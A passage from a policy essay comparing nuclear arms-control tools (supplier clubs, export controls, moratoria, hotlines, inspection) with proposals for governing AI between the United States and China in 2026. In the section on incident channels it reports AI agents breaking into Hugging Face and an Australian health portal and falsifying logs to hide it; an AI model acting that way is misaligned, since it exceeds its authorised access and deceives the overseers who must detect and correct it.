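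Miller's two reasons are that an energy programme attracts inspectors and spies, and that it makes sanctions more expensive for the country that runs it. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting states. A government that cheated could lose its fuel and, eventually, part of its electricity.

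Both findings can be true, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of help and Miller counted power reactors. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation afterwards, but India kept the reactor and the skills. A supplier has lasting leverage over a country whose power station needs imported fuel, but it can't take back training.

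An AI agency that offered help would face the same choice. A company that lets foreign customers use its model over the internet can cut them off, much as a fuel supplier can, but it loses that power if it gives them the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Access that can be withdrawn encourages more restraint, although a government that expects to lose it in a crisis will value it less.

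Suppliers also lose leverage when they compete. Egypt arranged Russian and Chinese help for its planned reactor at El Dabaa while refusing an Additional Protocol (Gibbons 2021). The Carnegie Endowment (2017) said that American allies could similarly buy fuel services elsewhere on easier terms. It suggested that the United States "buy out" an ally's sensitive programme with political, economic and military assistance, because refusal and coercion were becoming harder to use.

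### When a leader should share

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager ask in *The IAEA Solution* whether the same kind of bargain could stop an AI race. Their model has two states, one of which is ahead by some number of discoveries. In each round, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings ordinary benefits. One discovery will also produce a transformative system, but nobody knows which one, and the state that makes that discovery first gains a large and lasting advantage.

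Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so its lead stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

In one numerical example, research reduces a state's payoff by 1 per round and yields a discovery 40% of the time. A discovery adds 0.9 per round for a state that has it alone, or 0.45 for each state if both have it. The laggard's accidents reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 per round. If the laggard accepts the deal, it can expect to gain knowledge just as fast as it would through its own research, and it avoids losing the 1 and its share of the accident losses, but it gives up its chance of winning. The leader loses 0.45 per round on each discovery it shares, but it is guaranteed to win and suffers fewer accidents.

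Whether both accept depends on how far apart they are:

| Leader's head start | Laggard would | Leader would | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Stop | Share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Stop | Keep its discoveries | Race |

A laggard that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to stop racing. If it is far behind, the leader has too little to fear from it and would rather not share its technology. In this example, winning is worth 5 more per round than losing. When Stafford and Trager cut the difference to 2, the deal failed no matter how far behind the laggard was, because the leader no longer had enough to lose from a race.

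The leader could offer money instead, but the laggard would then fall further behind each year. At some point it would no longer pose a threat and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money from the start. Shared technology keeps it close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. (For other values in the model, only money works.)

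Some deals hold even if the laggard can do research in secret. The laggard is better off not cheating when the decisive system is many rounds away, or when accidents are so likely or so harmful that they outweigh the chance of winning. In other cases the laggard would cheat, and a leader that expects this won't share its technology.

Sharing could backfire in at least two ways. When ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out of the race on its own, so a leader that helped it keep up would be sustaining a rival that would otherwise have quit. And if a deal collapses after several years, both states resume the race closer to the transformative system than when they made the deal. Stafford and Trager also assume that knowledge the leader has already tested is safe in the laggard's hands, which is doubtful for a model that can find software weaknesses.

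The bargain requires the laggard to accept second place, which is the hardest part to apply to China. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that countries under another state's nuclear umbrella will take risks that major powers would not. Japan could go without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend it. China has no such protector, so the bargain probably suits middle powers better than the main rival.

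### From a common list to a refused licence

Suppliers can also cooperate to withhold technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting in 1975 in response to India's 1974 nuclear test and now has 48 members. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries announced in 1987, has 35. Neither is based on a treaty, has inspectors or can punish anyone, and both decide by consensus. Their members agree on lists of sensitive goods and guidelines for exporting them, which they apply through their own laws.

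The pressure gauges used in uranium enrichment plants show how this works:

1. **The common list.** The nuclear group lists gauges that measure absolute pressure accurately and have parts made of materials, such as nickel alloys, that resist corrosive uranium gas. Chip factories use them too.
2. **National law.** The United States and the European Union copy the entry into their export rules. An exporter can ignore the group's guidelines but goes to prison for breaking the law.
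3. **The application.** The manufacturer applies for a licence and names the buyer and the intended use.
4. **The review.** Officials look into the buyer. The guidelines advise them to refuse if there is an unacceptable risk that the gauges will end up in a bomb programme or an uninspected enrichment plant.
5. **The refusal.** The government refuses the licence and notifies the other members, who are expected to consult it before they approve essentially the same sale.

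The last step addresses the competition that weakened suppliers in Egypt. A government has less reason to turn down a sale if a company from a rival country will take the order.

The procedure depends on knowing who the buyer is. Between 2009 and 2012, employees at the Shanghai subsidiary of an American manufacturer obtained licences for such gauges by naming false customers. Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, helped send more than 1,000 of them on to Iran. An American court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2016.

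### What refusals achieved

The missile group's best-known success is the cancellation of the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing in the 1980s with money from Egypt and Iraq and technology from West European companies. It was meant to carry about 500 kilograms around 1,000 kilometres. After 1987 European governments began to restrict the companies' sales, and in 1988 American agents arrested an Egyptian-born engineer who was trying to ship missile materials to Egypt. Egypt pulled out, and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, cancelled the project in the early 1990s. Argentina was also short of money, under American pressure and keen to repair its relations with the West. The export restrictions made the missile slower and more expensive to develop at a time when its sponsors had other reasons to reconsider.

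Refusals have also helped limit the spread of the most sensitive nuclear equipment. Miller describes how in the 1970s the United States opposed sales to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan of technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. In every case it stopped all or part of the sale or secured stricter safeguards.

The failures mostly involved countries outside the clubs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and built Pakistan's enrichment programme with parts from European suppliers. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A workshop in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya, and his network shipped them through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The network had been selling for well over a decade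 when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying the parts in October 2003.

North Korea did not need permission to sell missiles either. It got Soviet-designed Scuds from Egypt, learned to copy them, and sold missiles to Iran, Syria and others. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen, but the United States let the ship continue because there were no legal grounds to seize the missiles. A supplier club can restrain a seller that wants to stay in good standing with the other members, but North Korea had no such aim.

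The Nuclear Suppliers Group failed to uphold its own rule when it exempted India in 2008. By 1992 the group required most customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India had not done so and had tested more weapons in 1998, but the United States asked the group to exempt it as part of a wider partnership. The group decides by consensus, which had let Russia wear down a majority in Geneva. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could each have blocked the exemption, but they gave way under American pressure. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an older agreement covered them.

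A country can also build the equipment itself. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq could get a nuclear weapons capability by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor. Iraq turned to enrichment instead, and American intelligence largely missed it.

### Advanced chips in late 2026

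Advanced AI chips come from fewer suppliers than centrifuge parts do. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest features. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the fast memory the chips use.

Washington began to exploit this on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later it tightened the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). By late November 2026 the controls worked roughly as follows:

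- **The most advanced chips.** American companies may not sell them to China.
- **Somewhat older chips.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, allows officials to approve some sales to China. Among other conditions, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires adequate security at the recipient and independent testing of the chips in the United States.
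- **Chinese companies abroad.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters in China needs a licence wherever it operates.
- **Rented compute.** On 16 November the bureau ordered overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their users. It also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), an AP report.

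The last rule addresses a large gap. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign computers could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

Smuggling is another gap. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them to China. Participants had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, prompted the November rule. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over possible diversion of chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The department still had not put the company on its trade blacklist when the affair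 became a scandal in November 2026. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ETV Bharat reports.

The United States has openly traded away controls as well. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that had extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, as part of a truce in which China paused new limits on its exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. China can also withhold technology and materials, a protection Argentina and Libya never had.

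China is also making more of its own chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Chinese regulators have since discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the United States would let them buy, which secures customers for Huawei while its chips are still worse than Nvidia's. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, but that the machine had not yet made working chips.

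### Could suppliers act for an AI agency?

The nuclear regime already links an agency to a group of suppliers. The IAEA inspects, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to sell only to countries that accept inspection. A country that refuses inspection can therefore lose its supplies without the IAEA having to punish it.

An AI agency could play a similar role by setting standards for data centres and certifying those that met them. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could then make certification a condition of an export licence. The United States has tried something similar on its own. In 2024 it created a programme that lets exporters ship chips to pre-approved data centres without a separate licence for each shipment, provided the centres meet strict security requirements, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.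 A much broader rule, issued in January 2025, offered advanced chips and models to countries and companies that accepted safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Buyers such as Brazil or Malaysia might accept an international inspector more readily than an American one, and common conditions would stop suppliers from undercutting one another. But the suppliers don't yet agree on those conditions. ETV Bharat reports that members of Congress want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Taiwan isn't a UN member and belongs to neither of the older supplier groups, so a UN agency could hardly give it a seat, yet no group of chip suppliers could work without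 it.

China's place would be harder to settle. If it joined a club that decides by consensus, it could veto any condition aimed at its own companies. If it stayed out, it would see the agency as a branch of American export policy and have little reason to admit the agency's inspectors. The United States would also have to let an outside body influence the export licences it now uses to bargain in trade talks.

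Even a well-run suppliers' club would not restrain its strongest member, the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle withhold chipmaking machines and chips from it, but both depend on it for their security. Nuclear suppliers never had to decide whether to withhold technology from the superpowers, which made their own weapons. The club's conditions would restrict countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, and might keep some of them from starting dangerous programmes.

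Withholding technology from China slows its laboratories, but it also gives Beijing a reason to build a chip industry that nobody else can cut off, and it deepens the fear that drives the security dilemma. It may even undermine a later bargain. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader shares technology only while the laggard is close enough to worry it, and American chip controls are meant to leave China further behind.

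## Parallel promises and crisis channels between rivals

Where suppliers cannot constrain the two strongest powers, each would have to restrain itself on condition that the other does the same. Washington and Moscow tried this several times with nuclear weapons, without a treaty in force or an agency to supervise them. One of these exchanges of promises took more weapons out of service than any previous treaty had, while another collapsed suddenly.

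### The test moratorium of 1958

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain were about to start their own series and went ahead. That August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. Moscow resumed testing before the talks opened, and it exploded two more devices in the first days of November before stopping. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it anyway. None of the three countries tested a bomb for the next 34 months.

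No inspectors checked the moratorium. Fallout and pressure waves revealed large explosions in the atmosphere, but small underground ones might have gone undetected. Experts meeting in Geneva in 1958 had proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, but nobody built it. The Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, which American officials did not count as weapons tests.

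The promise not to test nuclear weapons had weakened before the Soviet Union broke it. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he said he would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. In July 1961, as the crisis over Berlin grew, Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for tests that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing against the tests but failed to persuade him. The tests began on 1 September, within two days of the public announcement. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made.

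Those explosions were impossible to miss, so they were detected almost immediately. But the United States needed two weeks to resume testing underground and almost eight months to resume in the atmosphere. By preparing in secret, the Soviet Union therefore got most of the advantage of a hidden breach, even though it tested openly. John F. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections. However, inspectors would have had to look for preparations, since the explosions could be detected without them. The AI pause in Gan's model has the same weakness, because both sides keep acquiring chips during it.

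### SALT II without ratification

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. It capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower ceilings for missiles carrying several warheads. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the Senate never held one. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed when he was a candidate, but as president he said in 1982 that the United States would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

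The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Both retired old submarines as new ones went to sea, and in 1985 Reagan gave up a missile submarine to stay under one of the limits in SALT II, which was never ratified. But the Soviet Union, which had about 2,500 launchers and bombers, never made the cuts that ratification would have required. The treaty slowed the growth in launchers, but the number of warheads kept rising.

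Reagan's officials accused Moscow of deploying a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed only one, and of encrypting data from missile tests. Moscow said the missile was an upgrade of an old one. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the limits would no longer guide American decisions, and in November the United States exceeded one of them by fitting another B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. (Even a ratified SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985.)

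The American breach did not set off a new race. Moscow said it would stay within the limits for the time being, and a year later the two countries signed the treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted deep cuts for his own economic and political reasons, so he had little interest in exceeding the limits, even though Reagan had freed him to do so.

### The withdrawals of 1991

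George H. W. Bush made a much larger offer on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. He said the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush did not require a treaty for any of this, though he called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. By comparison, the START treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate.

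These announcements, now called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, worked quickly because both governments had begun to see the weapons as a liability. American short-range missiles in West Germany could reach little besides newly united Germany and countries that had just left the Soviet bloc. Thousands of Soviet warheads were scattered across republics about to become independent, and both governments feared losing track of them. Bush reported in July 1992 that the American withdrawals were complete.

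The two sides never agreed on how to verify these promises. Neither declared how many weapons it had started with, and there were no inspections. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, later estimated that Moscow had promised to eliminate about 13,700 warheads. Russia has reported large reductions, but outsiders cannot confirm the figures. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments, and the Russian foreign ministry replied that these had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. In more recent compliance reports, the United States says Russia has kept nuclear warheads for ground-launched weapons that it had promised to give up. The United States has estimated Russia's stock of short-range nuclear weapons at 1,000 to 2,000.

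Even if the accusation is right, Russia gave up most of what it had. The doubts mattered more later, when relations worsened and no one had a baseline for settling the argument.

### New START's limits after February 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The last inspection took place in early 2020, before the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to stay within the limits.

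In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits of New START for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without a formal American acceptance, and Trump called for a new treaty instead. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, then told parliament that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. Congress had already set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty, and had barred the Pentagon from committing the money before March 2026.

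It is hard to tell from public evidence whether both countries are still within the limits. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries, which the inspections were mainly meant to check. Both countries have spare warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles. Putin's offer expires in February 2027, so the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen was a natural occasion to renew it. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the full text of what the three leaders agreed there, does not mention the limits.

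### Hotlines

Promises of restraint cover what states choose to do, while crisis channels are for events that neither side chose or that one side might misread. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It carried typed messages because they left less room for mistranslation than a spoken conversation. Trained staff worked at each end around the clock and tested the line every hour.

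The best-known early use of the hotline between Washington and Moscow came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean would not mistake the aircraft for an attack on Egypt. The message was true, the Soviet navy could watch where the aircraft went, and neither country wanted to fight.

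American channels to Beijing have a worse record than the hotline to Moscow, which Soviet leaders used to keep a crisis under control. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. The two militaries later installed a telephone link, but in February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to withhold contact to show displeasure, and a new line for AI incidents will not change that habit by itself.

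### The Stockholm Document and its successor

In September 1986, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War adopted the Stockholm Document, a set of political commitments about military exercises in Europe. States had to announce activities involving 13,000 troops or 300 tanks at least 42 days ahead, and invite observers if there were 17,000 troops or more. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36, and it had no right to refuse. (It did not have to accept more than three inspections a year.)

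After resisting foreign military inspectors on its territory for decades, the Soviet Union admitted an American team to an exercise near Minsk in August 1987 under a document that was not a treaty. The case is relevant to a nonbinding AI agency because it shows that states can grant a right of inspection without a legal obligation. But Gorbachev had decided that he could gain more from openness than from secrecy, and letting foreigners count troops on exercise is fairly easy.

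The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm Document in 1990, and states revised it several times up to 2011. It lowered the threshold for giving notice of an exercise to 9,000 troops and for inviting observers to 13,000, added yearly exchanges of information, and allowed a state worried by unusual military activity to demand an explanation within 48 hours. It kept the Stockholm Document's exemption for surprise exercises, which a state need not announce in advance. Russia used this exemption repeatedly. It also declared troop numbers just below the threshold for observers, as in 2017, when it reported 12,700 troops for an exercise that several Western governments thought was much larger.

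In February 2022, with well over 100,000 Russian troops near its borders, Ukraine invoked the procedure for unusual activity. Russia did not explain the build-up, stayed away from the meeting Ukraine then requested, and invaded on 24 February. It had also turned down inspections that winter, citing the pandemic.

The document could not have prevented the invasion by correcting a misunderstanding, because there was none. Satellites had shown the troops for months, and American officials had said publicly what they thought Russia intended. The procedure did produce one useful piece of evidence, Russia's refusal to answer, but other governments still had to decide what to do about it. The AI equivalent would be a country that attends every dialogue session but declines to answer the one question that worries its rival.

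### What the United States and China have said about AI

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first leaders' promise on military AI in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy, which promised human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. There was little public sign that China planned to hand the decision to a machine, so neither side is known to have given anything up. The Lima statement left out the software leaders would use to judge whether an attack was under way, which may be where AI could do the most harm in a crisis lasting minutes.

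U.S. and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden, so the Trump administration had little to build on. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) nevertheless describes talks held around the September 2026 summit as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

The US and Chinese governments described September's dialogue and incident channel in nearly the same words, except that China wrote "AI" where the United States wrote "super intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese one. Neither government defined an incident in its announcement. China's foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according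 to an AP report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations on 10 November, saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could be useful even between rivals, because if each knows how the other looks for dangerous behaviour, it has some basis for judging whether the other's released models are likely to get out of control.

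### What the Shenzhen meetings settled

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

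Those are different promises. Under the first, a person would have to take part each time a warship's defensive gun picked out an incoming missile, even though such guns have automatic modes so that they can react faster than a person can. Under the second, a general could approve a campaign in the morning and leave drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike. The United States had a part in deleting human review of targets from the Geneva text, which suggests the looser reading.

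China has not confirmed either version in public. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reports that, in the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for closer communication to prevent security risks from AI and to keep it always under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives similar wording from Xinhua alongside Bessent's, and only Bessent's refers to military decisions. Xi's wording could apply to civilian AI as well as to weapons. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks.

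A spoken understanding can still affect what a rival expects, especially if both leaders repeat it to their own generals, but the one between Trump and Xi gives nobody a way to notice a breach. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. An outside observer of a drone strike can't usually tell whether a person approved the target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that governments still lack concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and that they should develop these first. Officials could do this without inspectors. American and Chinese officers could work through the scenarios together and find out which decisions each side means to keep in human hands.

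The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day covers UN reform, refined fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials before international courts, and nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but set no date for it. The declaration does not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Putin acknowledged it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

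Bessent described a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), but Trump and Xi announced no arms control talks. China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, while the United States and Russia had more than 5,000 each. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, says in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that three-way negotiations are neither fair nor realistic at this stage. Beijing might make the same argument about AI and reject equal limits until it believes it has caught up.

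The meetings also left the rivalry over chips unchanged. Washington had tightened its rules on rented computing power three days earlier. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and Trump told reporters on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to CBS News, as cited by Global Times. If one victory does settle the contest, the repeated game breaks down because the loser gets no later round.

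### What an incident channel would need

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a model for the missing definition. The two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems. Including unexplained incidents was useful because a government could send a message before it knew the cause.

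An AI version is harder to write. The Straits Times reported that Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible, but American and Chinese intelligence services routinely break into each other's networks without announcing it, and a government that reported one intrusion as an accident would invite questions about all the others.

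The two sides then need a threshold for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the threshold to be higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning but could overwhelm the people on duty with minor cases. Chan's would avoid that problem, but by the time a hospital has shut down, the victim's government may already have decided that it was under attack. Two levels would probably work better than one. Technical staff could exchange routine reports of unauthorized access and alert senior officials within hours to anything that affected power grids, hospitals or military networks.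 Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

A government can only report what it knows, so Triolo says that each country would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows why. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the site and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the US government could have spent that week truthfully denying that it knew of any attack from an American company.

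Each end also needs people whose job is to answer, and Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. They would need authority to speak for their government at night and enough knowledge to read an access log. They would also need a way to protect what they learn, because a useful report reveals how an American system got in and which Chinese defences failed. Triolo thinks the channel will survive tense periods only if the two sides protect such information well.

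The hardest problem is convincing the other government that an incident is an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A state that had launched a real attack would also call it an accident, so the claim alone, like a signature on a declaration, carries little information. Washington could make its claim more credible by taking steps an attacker would be reluctant to take, such as shutting the agents down while Beijing watched its own networks recover, or handing over the addresses and credentials the agents were using.

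As of late November, neither government appears to have published a definition, a threshold or a list of contacts. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

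### When parallel promises hold

| Restraint | Could the rival see a breach? | What each side gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Explosions yes, preparations no | Tests that weapons designers still wanted | Collapsed after 34 months |
| SALT II limits, 1979 | Mostly, by satellite | Extra launchers, but not extra warheads | Largely held for about seven years |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | Only in part | Short-range weapons that had become a liability | American part complete, Russian part disputed |
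| New START limits since February 2026 | Launchers yes, warheads no | The option of loading spare warheads | Uncertain |
| Human control of military AI, November 2026 | No | Nothing known | Too early to judge |

Visibility helped, but it wasn't enough to save the test moratorium and wasn't essential in 1991. Governments' willingness to give up the weapons explains more. The 1991 promises were the least verified of the nuclear cases but removed the most weapons, since Bush would have wanted many of them out of Europe whatever Moscow did. That also makes the effect of the promises hard to measure, as with the Moscow Treaty. Gorbachev's reply is better evidence of an effect, because he probably wouldn't have promised so much so soon if Bush hadn't moved first.

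Some military AI systems are candidates for a similar exchange. Each government might be glad to give up systems that could start a war it didn't want, such as software that launches a retaliatory cyberattack without human approval. A promise to give up fast target recognition or the best model for finding software weaknesses would be much more like the test moratorium, with impatient designers on both sides.

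Every case that went well had leaders who wanted the result, but that is the least dependable condition. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is a reason to expect restraint only until Trump's term ends, in January 2029 at the latest. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told AP that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an attempt to make stability more durable. SALT II shows that restraint can survive a change of president, even when the new president campaigned against the treaty, if the military has already planned around its limits.

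### What a standing agency would add

An international agency would not help rivals exchange parallel promises any faster. Bush and Gorbachev exchanged theirs on nuclear weapons within eight days in 1991, and an agency with a board and a budget committee would have taken longer.

A standing body can deal with the small questions that leaders don't have time for. In 1972 the first SALT agreements set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegates, its only members, discussed compliance in private. It could not inspect or punish anyone. In 1976 the Soviet delegates admitted to the commission that their side was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and agreed to hold new submarines back from sea trials until the dismantling was finished. The commission could clear up misunderstandings when both governments wanted the limits to last, but it settled much less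 in the 1980s, when Washington preferred to make its accusations in public.

An international agency would have a stronger case for a role when incidents affect other countries. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal, and Australia is not part of a channel between Washington and Beijing. The nuclear precedent is Chernobyl. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and before Moscow had announced anything. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to notify other countries, directly or through the IAEA, of accidents that could affect them. The convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognized nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

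An AI agency could run a similar service without the power to give orders. It could keep a list of contacts, publish a common definition of an incident, and relay reports to countries that the United States and China might forget to notify. The two powers would probably still settle the most dangerous cases between themselves.

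## What an AI inspectorate could see

A channel between Washington and Beijing would carry only what each government chose to report, but mutual restraint also requires each side to learn what the other would rather hide. An agency without enforcement powers could help most by shortening the time it takes to detect hidden activity. Whether it could do this for AI depends on what inspectors could find out and what else they would learn in the process.

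### Why inspection can undermine an agreement

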